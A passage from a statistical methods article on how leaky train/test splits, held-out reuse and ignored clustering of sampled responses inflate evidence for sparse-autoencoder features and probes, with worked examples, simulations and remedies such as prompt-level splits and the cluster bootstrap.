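All responses to a prompt have the same label, so the difference in means between labels can be computed from these prompt averages, and the feature's two estimates of that difference have the same correlation $r$. With $\rho = 0.3$ and $m = 5$, $r$ is 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68.

A null feature that scored $z$ on the selection split now has an expected held-out score of $rz$ instead of zero. Null candidates average 2.8 on the selection split, so they average about 1.9 on the held-out split, and about half of them pass the ordinary 5% test. The table gives results for other values of $\rho$, again for 200 null candidates.

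| Correlation between responses to one prompt | Correlation between the two estimates | Average held-out z | Candidates whose 95% interval excludes zero, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 1.9 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.4 | 148 |

A correlation of 0.05, which few researchers would notice, triples the number of false replications. At a correlation of 0.3, nearly all of the 200 null candidates keep their sign, and about two pass even the corrected threshold of 0.05/200.

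All these figures assume that the standard errors account for the grouping of responses by prompt; ignoring the grouping would let even more null features through. Sampling more responses per prompt makes the leakage worse. With 50 responses per prompt in each split, the correlation between the two estimates rises from 0.68 to 0.96, because averaging removes the noise that differs between the splits but keeps the prompt effects they share.

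### Why a bootstrap cannot repair a leaky split

Resampling whole prompts in the held-out split does not fix the problem afterwards, because the interval stays centred on an inflated estimate, just as it does with a bootstrap on the selection split. In the sailing example, the resampled datasets would on average contain the four boat prompts as often as the original data.

The only repair is to split the data again by prompt and repeat the whole selection on one half, or to keep the candidate list and test it on responses to new prompts. Re-splitting works only if the rerun uses nothing learned from the first attempt. If someone has already decided to focus on one layer after seeing the leaky results, that decision was based on every prompt, including those in the new held-out half.

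Researchers can also check a pipeline for leakage directly by shuffling the labels among prompts, so that all ten responses to a prompt still share a label, and rerunning both the selection and the held-out test. No feature has a real association with the shuffled labels. About 5 of the 200 candidates should still pass in the selected direction if the split is clean and the features are independent, compared with about 96 under the leaky split above. The labels have to be shuffled by prompt because shuffling them among individual responses would break the link between prompt and label and make a leaky pipeline look clean.

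### How much leakage inflates published scores

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured this kind of leakage with the same number of responses per prompt as the running example. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained classifiers to detect false answers from a language model's internal activations. They used 75% of the data for training. If answers are divided at random, a question has answers on both sides with probability

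$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944 .$$

They then evaluated each classifier with both splits, keeping the answers, labels and training procedure the same. Splitting by answer gave a higher AUROC every time, and the gap ranged from less than one percentage point to more than 13. The gap was largest for a method called HARP, which scored 81.0% when split by answer and 67.7% when split by question. The training and test sets were almost the same size either way, so a reader couldn't tell from the reported totals which split a paper had used. HARP's released code splits by answer.

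These classifiers combined many activations, and a flexible classifier can learn to recognise individual questions in a way that a single feature can't. The size of the inflation therefore doesn't apply to feature screening, though the cause is the same.

Sharma and colleagues also report a score that compares only answers to the same question. A classifier that only recognises which questions are difficult gets 50% on it. Feature studies can use the same comparison when labels vary within a prompt, for instance when a judge labels each response as deceptive or honest. It can't be used in the running example, because all ten responses to a prompt have the same label.

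A median over many datasets can hide leakage. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained linear probes on language models that were reading sequences from simple random processes. At each position, the probes predicted the probabilities of the process's hidden states. Neighbouring positions have similar probabilities, so a random split of positions puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median share of variance explained fell only slightly, from 0.986 with a random split to 0.976 when the test positions came from a different sequence. But for one process at one extreme setting, the figure for Qwen3.5-9B was 0.88 with a random split, 0.74 on a different sequence and 0.64 on a separate stretch of the same sequence.

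### Choosing the unit to split by

Responses should go into splits in whole clusters, and the right cluster is often larger than a prompt. Suppose the 200 prompts came from 20 templates with ten prompts each, and that each template appeared under only one label. Responses to the same prompt correlate at 0.3, as before, and responses to different prompts from the same template correlate at just 0.1. If the researchers split by prompt, five prompts from each template go into each half. A template's average in one half has variance

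$$0.1 + \frac{0.2}{5} + \frac{0.7}{50} = 0.154,$$

of which 0.1 is common to both halves. A null feature's two estimates therefore correlate at 0.1/0.154, or 0.65. That is nearly as bad as splitting by response, although the researchers kept every prompt intact. If they had instead used every template equally often under both labels in each half, the template effects would largely cancel in the difference between labels. Balancing the design in this way is worth doing whenever it's possible.

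A good rule is to split the data by the largest unit whose members share chance similarities. For sampled responses, this is usually the prompt or the template. For tokens it is the document, since tokens from one document share a topic and style, and for proteins it is the family. The choice of unit also determines how far a successful replication generalizes. Features that pass after a split by prompt should hold for new prompts from the same templates but may not hold for new templates.

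Several recent studies split their data this way. *READER* (2026), which identifies the language model behind a set of responses, divides 500 prompts into five groups and keeps all 100 responses to a prompt in the same group. *ESSI* (2026), which searches for autoencoder features that represent visual concepts, splits by image, so patches of one image never appear on both sides of the split.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests subject-verb agreement on 32,000 prompts, made by combining ten sentence templates with 40 subject words and 20 distractor words in singular and plural forms. The study uses separate templates and words for calibration, feature selection, validation, testing and final confirmation. If the templates are divided evenly, each stage has only two, so a result on thousands of test prompts may depend on two sentence patterns.

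Splitting prompts by two properties at once also leaves less usable data. If researchers assign half the templates and half the words to selection and the rest to testing, then half of all possible prompts pair a selection template with a test word, or a test template with a selection word. Researchers have to discard those prompts or avoid generating them.

### A measured case: VFUSE

Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, compared a random split of the data with a clustered one. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two protein models and fitted classifiers to separate hazardous proteins from harmless ones. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Related proteins tend to have similar sequences and structures, so a classifier may recognise a family it has seen without having learned anything general about hazard. To prevent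 this, the clustered split grouped proteins by sequence similarity, with a cut-off of 30% identity, and kept each group in the same fold.

Their best classifier had an average AUROC of 0.877 with a random split (standard deviation 0.025 over five folds) and 0.817 with the family-clustered split (standard deviation 0.102). Leakage would produce a gap in this direction, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The five clustered results were 0.982, 0.770, 0.777, 0.717 and 0.838, and without the first they average 0.78. If we treat the folds as independent, though they share training data and so aren't quite, the standard error of the 0.06 gap is about 0.05. On these numbers alone, it is quite possible that there is no real gap.

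The rest of their results make leakage more plausible. Yu and Olson report 14 pairs of averages for different models, layers, datasets and types of input. The random split gave the higher average in 13 pairs and the two splits tied in the other. These pairs reuse the same proteins, so they are far from 14 separate confirmations. (The text of the paper gives the best classifier's gap as 0.13, but its table of results implies 0.06.)

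The average under the clustered split also varied four times as much from fold to fold as the average under the random split. This is common when whole families are kept together, because the number of independent units is then the number of families, and a test set of about 55 proteins may contain only a few large families. The narrow spread under the random split understates how much the classifier's performance would vary on proteins from new families.

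Yu and Olson clustered the data only for the classifier. They applied a rank-sum test to each of 12,288 features and corrected for the number of tests, which gave about 340 significant features at the layer with the best classifier. The rank-sum test assumes the proteins are independent. A feature that responds to one large family of hazardous proteins could easily pass it, so the clustered AUROC doesn't validate those 340 features.

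### Reusing the held-out split

A held-out split can be clean at first and become contaminated through use. Suppose the researchers test their 200 candidates on it using mean pooling and are disappointed by the results. They try the maximum, then a different firing threshold, then another layer, and report whichever version replicates best. Each choice after the first depends on the held-out data, which has become a second selection split.

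The damage depends on how freely they choose. Imagine three pooling rules and four thresholds, which make twelve versions of the analysis, and 200 null candidates. If the researchers pick the single version with the most replications and use it for every feature, the expected number of false replications rises from 5 to about 9. If they pick the best version separately for each feature, it rises to about 52, since a null feature has a 26% chance of passing at least one of twelve tests. (Both figures assume that features and versions are independent. Versions of one analysis usually agree more than that, which would make the second figure smaller.)

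Choosing the best-scoring layer can also make chance performance look like a real association. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to detect correct answers to medical questions and, as a check, retrained them on shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged over all layers was 0.488, which is about chance. But the best layer for each combination of model and writing style averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one case. A best-layer score of 0.58 would therefore look meaningful when compared with 0.5, even though shuffled labels can produce a score that high.

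*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses a direction's highest AUROC across layers as its score, after replacing any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. The paper rightly concludes that this score should be compared with the score a direction with no content gets when its best layer is chosen in the same way. It builds such directions by randomly flipping the sign of each question's contribution. This method can account for any choice that a program can repeat, but not for one somebody made after looking at a plot.

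In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how misleading a reused held-out set can be. They generated 10,000 random variables and a random label, with 10,000 observations in each split, so no classifier could truly do better than 50% accuracy. Their simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlations with the label had the same sign on both splits and exceeded one standard deviation on each. A classifier built from 500 of these variables appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the same held-out split.

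The figure follows from the selection rule, which keeps only correlations that exceed one standard deviation. Random correlations that pass this threshold average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015 with 10,000 observations. Over 500 variables, they shift the classifier's total by about 7.6, and the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63% of the time. Each correlation is small, but the analyst used the held-out split to choose the signs of all 500, so a test on the same split counts these chance correlations as successes.

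A feature study repeats this mistake if it keeps only the candidates that have the same sign on the held-out split, combines them into a detector, and reports the detector's accuracy on that split. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap don't solve the problem, because the same observations would still be used both to check the variables and to test the classifier.

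### Third splits, fresh prompts and the reusable holdout

The simplest remedy is a third split. Researchers choose candidate features on the first split, compare layers, pooling rules and autoencoders on the second, and test on the third only after fixing all these choices. The second split needs its own name because data described as held-out may be used for tuning. *ESSI*, for example, uses its held-out images to decide how many features to keep. This is sensible, but it makes them tuning data, so an accuracy measured on them would tend to be too high.

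A third split reduces power. If the researchers in the running example reserve 50 of their 100 held-out prompts for tuning, a feature with a true $z$ of 2 on the full held-out split has a true $z$ of 1.4 on the remaining 50 prompts. Its chance of passing an uncorrected test falls from 52% to 29%. They can avoid this by tuning inside the selection split, using cross-validation that keeps each prompt's responses in the same fold, and leaving the held-out split at full size.

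Researchers who have already looked at the held-out results can sometimes correct for this if they learned very little. If what they learned amounts to $k$ yes-or-no answers, it could have led them to at most $2^k$ different analyses, so dividing the significance threshold by $2^k$ controls the error rate. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this result. After three answers to the question "did the analysis pass?", a 5% threshold drops to about 0.6%. But a table showing which of 200 candidates passed contains 200 such answers, and dividing by $2^{200}$ makes the threshold too small to use.

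Their main proposal, the reusable holdout, limits what researchers learn in the first place. An algorithm called Thresholdout stands between them and the held-out split. They submit a quantity $\phi$ that lies between 0 and 1 for each observation, such as whether a feature fired. The algorithm compares its average on the selection split, $\mathcal{E}_t[\phi]$, with its average on the held-out split, $\mathcal{E}_h[\phi]$, and returns

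$$\begin{cases} \mathcal{E}_t[\phi] & \text{if } |\mathcal{E}_h[\phi]-\mathcal{E}_t[\phi]| \le T + \text{noise}, \\ \mathcal{E}_h[\phi] + \text{noise} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the training and held-out averages roughly agree, Thresholdout returns the training average, so the researchers learn only that it held up. When the averages disagree, Thresholdout returns the held-out average with noise added and deducts one unit from a budget $B$. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the held-out split. In another simulation, where 20 of the variables had real associations, the analyst still found a good classifier.

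Thresholdout is poorly suited to feature screening. The first estimates for candidate features are likely to be inflated, so a large number of queries could use some of the budget. The formal guarantee also needs far more data than these studies have. For 200 queries, a budget of one, an error of at most 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 1.5 million independent observations, while the held-out split in the running example has 100 independent prompts. Dwork and colleagues prevented overfitting in their simulations with less noise than the proof requires, so the method may work with much less data, but researchers would then be relying on simulations instead of a guarantee. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative for a wider range of hypotheses, in which scientists explore one dataset with any tools they like and use a protected holdout only to confirm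 hypotheses before publication.

For most studies of language-model features, writing new prompts is the better option. Researchers can write another 100 prompts in a few days, and the study design determines their labels, whereas a fresh sample in medicine may take years to collect. The new prompts should come from the same process as the old ones, with the same writing instructions and balance of topics. Otherwise, if a feature fails on the new prompts, the researchers won't know whether the original association was noise or the new prompts were different.

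## Confidence intervals that resample whole clusters

Even with a clean held-out split, researchers can misjudge how precisely they have measured an association. The held-out split in the running example has 1,000 responses, but they come from only 100 prompts. The feature for text about sailing, for instance, tends to fire in all ten responses to a prompt or in none, so once researchers have seen the first response, they learn little about that feature from the other nine.

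Pseudoreplication is the error of counting repeated measurements of one unit as independent observations. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) attributes the idea to the ecologist Hurlbert and cites similar warnings from survey sampling, economics and the evaluation of language models.

### How much ten responses are worth

The difference in means is a weighted sum of activations, with positive weights for responses labelled 1 and negative weights for those labelled 0. When two responses to the same prompt share some noise, that noise adds up if they have the same label and cancels if they don't. With $n$ responses per prompt, the variance of the difference is the ordinary variance multiplied by

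$$1 + (n-1)\,\rho_{\text{label}}\,\rho_{\text{activation}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{activation}}$ is the correlation between a feature's activations on two responses to one prompt, and $\rho_{\text{label}}$ is the same correlation for the labels.

In the running example, all ten responses to a prompt have the same label, so $\rho_{\text{label}} = 1$. With $\rho_{\text{activation}} = 0.3$, the variance inflation is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$. The true standard error is therefore 1.9 times the ordinary one, and the 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 270 independent ones. A score of 1.96 under the ordinary formula falls to 1.02 with the true standard error. About 31 of 200 null candidates would therefore pass in the selected direction, instead of 5.

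The correction can be large for a single feature. For the feature that fires in 50 of 500 incentive responses and 10 of the 500 others, the difference in firing rates seemed to be 5.4 standard errors from zero. Inflating the variance by a factor of 3.7 reduces this to 2.8 standard errors and raises the p-value from below one in ten million to about 0.005.

If a judge labels each response separately, the label can vary within a prompt and the inflation is smaller. The table keeps $\rho_{\text{activation}}$ at 0.3 and assumes that half of all responses have each label.

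| Labels of the ten responses to a prompt | Label correlation | Variance inflation | Null candidates passing out of 200 if clusters are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 3.7 | 31 |
| Eight of one kind, two of the other | 0.29 | 1.8 | 14 |
| Unrelated to the prompt | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Five of each in every prompt | −0.11 | 0.7 | 2 |

In the last row, the inflation is below 1 because every prompt contributes equally to both groups, so the prompt's effect cancels out. Ignoring clusters then makes the confidence intervals too wide, and the analysis will miss some real associations.

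No single correction factor works for a whole dictionary, because $\rho_{\text{activation}}$ differs between features. A topic feature may have a correlation of 0.9, and a punctuation feature a correlation near zero. If researchers ignore clusters, a null topic feature passes in the selected direction 26% of the time and a null punctuation feature 2.5% of the time. The features that pass by mistake therefore mostly track what a prompt is about. Ranking by the standardised difference on the selection split favours the same features, since their differences vary more by chance. Researchers can avoid this by ranking on the difference divided by a standard error that allows for clusters.

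A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for at least one language-model test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary and clustered standard errors on three such tests. On MGSM, which has 250 grade-school maths problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. For clusters of ten, that implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same problem. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has three or four per passage. These results are for scores, not feature activations, so researchers still have to estimate the correlation for each feature.

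Sampling more responses per prompt soon stops helping much. In the running example, ten responses per prompt reduce the variance by 63% compared with one, and no number of responses could reduce it by more than 70%. Adding new prompts helps much more. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calculates the 95% interval for a 90% performance score measured on a total of 400 texts, with a correlation of 0.1 between texts by the same person. The interval is ±4.3 percentage points with ten texts per person and ±9.3 points with fifty.

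Whether to allow for clusters depends on the claim as well as the correlation within clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite Abadie and colleagues for the principle that the need to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatment. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population in simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, although many people had contributed several texts. In the running example, the researchers sampled prompts and assigned the incentive by prompt, so they need to cluster by prompt unless they want to describe only these 100 prompts. Among these prompts, the sailing feature really is associated with the incentive, because more of the incentive prompts happen to mention boats.

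### The cluster bootstrap, step by step

The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty by imitating the way the researchers collected the data. They sampled prompts, so the bootstrap samples prompts too:

1. Fix the candidate features, the pooling rule, the association score and the direction of each association, using only the selection split.
2. Draw 50 prompts with replacement from the 50 held-out incentive prompts, and another 50 from the 50 held-out prompts without an incentive. Some prompts will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
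3. Keep all ten responses to each drawn prompt, and count them again each time the prompt appears.
4. Recompute the association for every candidate on this new dataset, including any standard deviation in the formula.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.
6. For each candidate, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recomputed associations as the ends of the 95% interval.

Drawing within label groups keeps 50 prompts with each label in every replicate, matching the study design. If labels vary within prompts, researchers should draw from all the prompts together. Each replicate should also use the same draw for every candidate, to preserve the correlations between features. Two thousand replicates are enough for a 95% interval, but p-values corrected for 200 candidates need many more.

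The cluster bootstrap works for any score, including AUROC and the log odds ratio, for which a clustered standard error is harder to derive. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain difference in means.

### Alternatives to the percentile interval

**Cluster-robust standard errors** use a formula instead of resampling. For the average of $N$ scores, let $D_c$ be the total of the differences between the scores in cluster $c$ and the overall average. Miller's formula is then, up to a negligible small-sample factor,

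$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

When the scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, their differences from it add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. In the running example, researchers can get nearly the same result by averaging each prompt's ten activations and comparing the two sets of 50 averages with an ordinary t-test. This takes one line of code and is easy for readers to check.

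The **studentized bootstrap** combines resampling with a standard error. In each replicate, researchers compute $t^* = (\hat\beta^* - \hat\beta)/\mathrm{se}^*$, where $\hat\beta$ is the original association, $\hat\beta^*$ is the recomputed one and $\mathrm{se}^*$ is its clustered standard error. With $q_p$ as the $p$-th quantile of the $t^*$ values, the interval is

$$\left[\hat\beta - q_{0.975}\,\mathrm{se},\;\; \hat\beta - q_{0.025}\,\mathrm{se}\right].$$

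The studentized bootstrap interval accounts for uncertainty in the estimated standard error, which the percentile interval ignores. It usually does better with few clusters or skewed activations, but can become unstable when some replicates have a standard error close to zero.

The **wild cluster bootstrap** keeps every prompt and changes the data instead. Researchers subtract the overall average from each activation, which imposes the null hypothesis of no association. In each replicate, they go through the prompts and, with probability one half, flip the signs of all ten of a prompt's deviations. They then recompute the t-statistic. The p-value is the share of replicates with a t-statistic at least as large as the real one. Economists often use this method when they have few clusters, but it can't produce small p-values with very few. Six clusters allow only 64 patterns of signs, and reversing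 every sign in a pattern leaves the absolute t-statistic unchanged, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below about 0.03.

The **hierarchical bootstrap** draws prompts with replacement and then redraws the responses within each prompt. Redrawing the responses counts some of the noise twice, because the original prompt averages already vary with the particular responses they contain. In the running example, a prompt's average has a variance of $0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37$ (in units of the variance of one activation). The hierarchical bootstrap gives about 0.43, which makes the interval about 8% too wide.

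### How often the intervals contain the truth

A method's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the true value. Measuring coverage requires knowing that value, so researchers use simulations.

Anglin simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each and a classifier that was right on 90% of texts, but its accuracy varied from person to person. The correlation between results for texts by the same person was about 0.11. Anglin then drew samples of 5 to 50 people from this population, 1,000 of each size, and computed 95% intervals by several methods. Each person contributed about 30 texts in one version and about three in the other.

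| Method, with about 30 texts per person | People in the sample | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Interval that ignores clusters | 5 to 50 | about 65% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 20 | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 20 | 94.7% |
| Formula adjusted for correlation and number of people | 20 | 94.7% |

The variance-inflation formula closely predicts the 65% coverage. With 30 texts per person and a correlation of 0.11, the inflation is 4.2, which implies 66% coverage. Both bootstraps in the table include Anglin's proposed correction, which adds an imaginary person with one correct and one incorrect classification. Without it, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage with 30 texts per person, and its coverage fell below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

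Anglin concludes that the hierarchical bootstrap is more accurate when people write a moderate number of texts, and the corrected cluster bootstrap when they write only a few. The hierarchical version probably does better in the first case because two errors cancel. With 20 people the percentile interval is too narrow, and redrawing texts widens it by about the right amount. With three texts per person, redrawing makes the interval too wide, and Anglin found coverage consistently above 95%. With 50 prompts per label, as in the running example, the percentile interval is only slightly too narrow, so the ordinary cluster bootstrap is the better choice.

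Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied to Miller that formulas based on normal approximations (the central limit theorem, or CLT) are unreliable in small evaluations. They simulated datasets of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies ranging from 0 to 1. Even with 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions, neither the ordinary nor the clustered formula had the right coverage in small datasets. They recommend Bayesian models instead. This doesn't contradict Miller's results, because Miller's tests had hundreds of clusters and thousands of questions. The running example is between these sizes, and the warning applies most to features with firing rates close to zero.

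Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for autoencoder features in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, which measures how closely the features of separately trained autoencoders correspond. They resample whole documents, use the same draws for every pair of autoencoders, and recompute the comparison each time. On synthetic data, their 95% intervals for four quantities at once had coverage of 94.5% to 95.5%. When they treated a fixed collection of children's stories as the population and drew samples from it, coverage ranged from 91.5% to 97.0%. Coverage fell well below 95% in another experiment, where rare documents strongly affected the estimates.

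### Few clusters

The interval's accuracy depends more on the number of clusters than on the number of responses. With few clusters, the percentile interval is too narrow because resampling slightly understates the variance and the percentiles don't account for error in the estimated variance. If prompt averages are normally distributed, the number of null candidates out of 200 that pass in the selected direction is about 5.5 with 50 clusters per label, about 8 with ten, and about 12 with five. The intended number is 5.

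Didenko and colleagues, citing Cameron and Miller, give about 50 clusters as a common minimum. They put the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. Fifty is a useful warning level, but clusters of very unequal size can cause problems even when there are many more than that.

Researchers may have fewer clusters than they think. In the earlier example, the prompts came from 20 templates, each of which appeared under only one label. Splitting by template leaves ten templates in the held-out split. If the researchers resample prompts, about 30 of 200 null candidates pass, almost as many as when they ignored clusters altogether. Resampling templates reduces this to about 12, and a t-test on the ten template averages reduces it to 5. However, power is low because the study now has ten observations.

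### Features that fire in only a few prompts

A feature can have few useful clusters even when the dataset has many. The feature from the earlier example fires in 50 incentive responses and 10 others. If all these firings come from six prompts, five with the incentive and one without, the evidence is 5 of 50 prompts against 1 of 50, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.20.

The log odds ratio of this feature is also undefined in about 36% of replicates, because they leave out the only incentive-free prompt on which the feature fires and the formula then divides by zero. Deleting these replicates would make the upper end of the interval too low, because they have the largest associations. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the ratio finite, but the upper end then depends on that arbitrary constant. Suvorikova and colleagues replace an undefined replicate with the original estimate and record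 how often this happens. If it happens in more than a percent or two of replicates, it is better to report the difference in firing rates, which is always defined.

Sometimes the rare prompts are missing from the sample itself, and no resampling method can then recover them. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example in which a fraction $p$ of documents strongly affects the true value. A sample of $N$ documents contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^N$, and in that case every replicate is identical and the interval has zero width. Coverage therefore can't exceed

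$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

which is 63% when $p$ is 1% and $N$ is 100. Anglin found the same pattern with independent texts. When a classifier was right 95% of the time and the sample had ten texts, the formula caps coverage at 40%, and the percentile bootstrap's coverage was 38%.

The percentile interval can also exclude zero too often. If a null feature fires in exactly four of the 100 held-out prompts, there is a 5.9% chance that all four include the incentive. When that happens, only 1.5% of bootstrap replicates omit all four prompts, and the difference is positive in the rest, so the 95% interval excludes zero. Such a feature therefore passes in the incentive direction more than twice as often as the intended 2.5%. With three or fewer firing prompts, the interval can't exclude zero, however strong the association is. Researchers should report how many distinct prompts each candidate fires in, and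 set a minimum before they look at the held-out split.

### Crossed clusters

Some datasets can't be split into independent clusters. For example, if researchers build prompts by combining every template with every topic, two prompts can share noise through either the template or the topic. Resampling only templates ignores the noise from topics, and vice versa.

For a difference in means, researchers can combine three clustered variances:

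$$V = V_{\text{template}} + V_{\text{topic}} - V_{\text{template and topic}} .$$

The subtraction removes the noise within each combination of template and topic, which the other two variances both include. A bootstrap version draws templates and topics separately, then weights each prompt by the number of times its template was drawn multiplied by the number of times its topic was drawn. Its intervals tend to be too wide. Each method needs a reasonable number of both templates and topics.

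A simpler check is to merge related clusters and recompute the interval. If the interval changes a lot, the smaller clusters weren't independent. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 959 questions with misleading context. They first resampled 489 clusters of questions that shared a source question or a US jurisdiction, using the same draws for all models and conditions. They then repeated the analysis with 132 larger groups, which also linked questions that shared documents or sources of wrong answers. The check isn't possible in a fully crossed design because the links would merge everything into one group.

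### A worked case: protein features in Boltz-1

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applies the cluster bootstrap to features of Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the autoencoder gives each position an activation for each of its 2,048 features. Positions in one protein aren't independent, so the bootstrap resamples whole proteins.

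They first had a language model describe features from the places where they fired most strongly. One description was that a feature fires on the histidine (a type of amino acid) in the "HRD motif", a short sequence found in enzymes called kinases. Before computing any results, they matched each description by hand to a type of amino acid and a category of sites in protein databases. They then calculated an enrichment:

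$$\frac{\text{share of the feature's firings on that amino acid that fall at such sites}}{\text{share of all occurrences of that amino acid that fall at such sites}} .$$

The HRD feature fired on nine of the 23 motifs in the data, and these nine made up 53% of its firings. Since only about 0.5% of all histidines are in the motif, the enrichment is 114. From 2,000 replicates, Jedryszek and Crook obtained a 95% percentile interval of 68 to 178. They accepted a description if the whole interval lay above 1. Four features for zinc-binding sites also passed, with enrichments between 6 and 13. The weakest had an interval of 2.8 to 11.4.

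The choice of comparison mattered much more than sampling error. Comparing the HRD feature with all amino acids instead of with other histidines would have given an enrichment of 4,516, mostly because the feature fires only on histidines.

A language-model judge found 17 features interpretable. Jedryszek and Crook could test the context descriptions of 16 of them, and 11 passed. Two of the five failures are based on only four and seven firings at the relevant sites. For one of these two, described as firing on tyrosine at the edge of disordered regions, the confidence interval for enrichment ran from 0.27 to 2.76. That range is compatible with both no enrichment and substantial enrichment, so the description is closer to untested than refuted.

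The HRD result is less secure than its interval suggests. Jedryszek and Crook wrote the hypothesis after seeing where the feature fired, and resampling can't correct for that. When they removed the proteins shown to the describing model, no result changed. But when they removed every protein that had supplied candidate examples, shown or not, the HRD feature had only two firings left, neither on the motif. This leaves almost no independent data for testing the description, although chance is a poor explanation for nine hits on such rare sites. Kinases are also related to one another, so proteins are probably too small a cluster for this feature, and resampling protein families would give a wider interval.

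Jedryszek and Crook resampled other units for other claims in the same study. One analysis combined features from 21 layers of Boltz-1 and found that a filter nearly doubled the share of features that matched known biology. Resampling whole layers gave an interval of 1.72 to 2.24 around the estimate of 1.97. That interval describes how much the result varies between layers of one model and gives no information about new proteins.

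### How often a feature would be selected again

The bootstrap described so far keeps the candidate list fixed and measures the uncertainty of each association. Researchers can also bootstrap the selection itself by resampling the prompts of the selection split, scoring all 16,384 features again, and keeping the top 200 each time. A feature's selection frequency is how often it makes the list, and these frequencies measure how much the list depends on the particular prompts. A claim that one feature is the strongest in the dictionary needs this check, because a fixed-list interval can't show whether another feature would have ranked first on other prompts.

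Neither a high selection frequency nor a bootstrap interval computed on the selection split is evidence of a real association. In an all-null dictionary, the scores in each resample contain the original noise plus new noise from resampling, so the cut-off for the top 200 rises from about 2.5 to about 3.5. The highest-scoring null feature, with an observed score of 4, makes the list in about 68% of resamples, and a typical null candidate, with a score of 2.8, makes it in about 23%. A real feature would make the list about as often as a null feature with the same observed score.

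A method called stability selection turns these frequencies into a bound on errors. Researchers repeatedly draw half of the prompts, keep the top 200 features each time, and report only features that make the list in at least 90% of the draws. If all null features are equally likely to be picked, and the procedure does no worse than guessing, the expected number of null features in the report is at most

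$$\frac{200^2}{(2 \times 0.9 - 1) \times 16{,}384} \approx 3 .$$

The condition that all null features are equally likely to be picked probably doesn't hold for autoencoder features. For example, if the score ignores clusters, topic features are more likely than other null features to be picked by chance.

In the literature on autoencoders, "stability" usually refers to whether an autoencoder trained from a different random starting point learns a similar feature. A feature can fail that test and still have a well-supported association. Jedryszek and Crook found that the HRD feature and all four zinc features fell below their stability threshold of 0.5, so filtering by stability would have discarded all five.

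## Correcting held-out tests for the number of candidates

If all 200 candidates in the running example were null, about 10 would still have held-out p-values below 0.05. Multiple-testing corrections therefore make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. Before choosing a correction, researchers have to decide which tests to count.

### Which tests belong to the family

The family is the set of tests that a correction covers. In the running example, the family is the 200 candidates, even though the researchers scored 16,384 features to find them. If the splits are independent, the search doesn't affect the noise in the held-out data, so a null candidate has a 1% chance of a held-out p-value below 0.01 however it was selected.

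Correcting for only the 200 candidates, rather than all 16,384 features, makes a real association much more likely to pass. Dividing 0.05 by 200 gives a p-value threshold of 0.00025, which requires a $z$-score beyond ±3.66. Dividing by 16,384 gives 0.000003, which requires ±4.67. A feature with a true $z$ of 4 passes the first threshold 63% of the time and the second 25% of the time.

Correcting only for the candidates on the list isn't valid if the held-out data influenced which features were listed. Suppose the researchers ranked features on all 2,000 responses and then tested the top 200 on the held-out half. If no feature in the dictionary had a real association, about 2.6 candidates would pass the threshold of 0.00025 (0.05/200) on average, instead of the intended 0.05. The researchers would have to divide 0.05 by 16,384 because they chose the 200 candidates partly by looking at held-out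 results for all 16,384 features.

The family also includes tests that nobody reports. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, to reanalyse the published scores of nine models on a multiple-choice test. Only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking mattered for the analysis, but the software had compared every pair, so the correction covered all 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps were not significant. Similarly, researchers who test 200 candidates under three pooling rules have run 600 tests, even if they publish only one table. They can shrink the family by dropping candidates before they look at the held-out results, but not afterwards.

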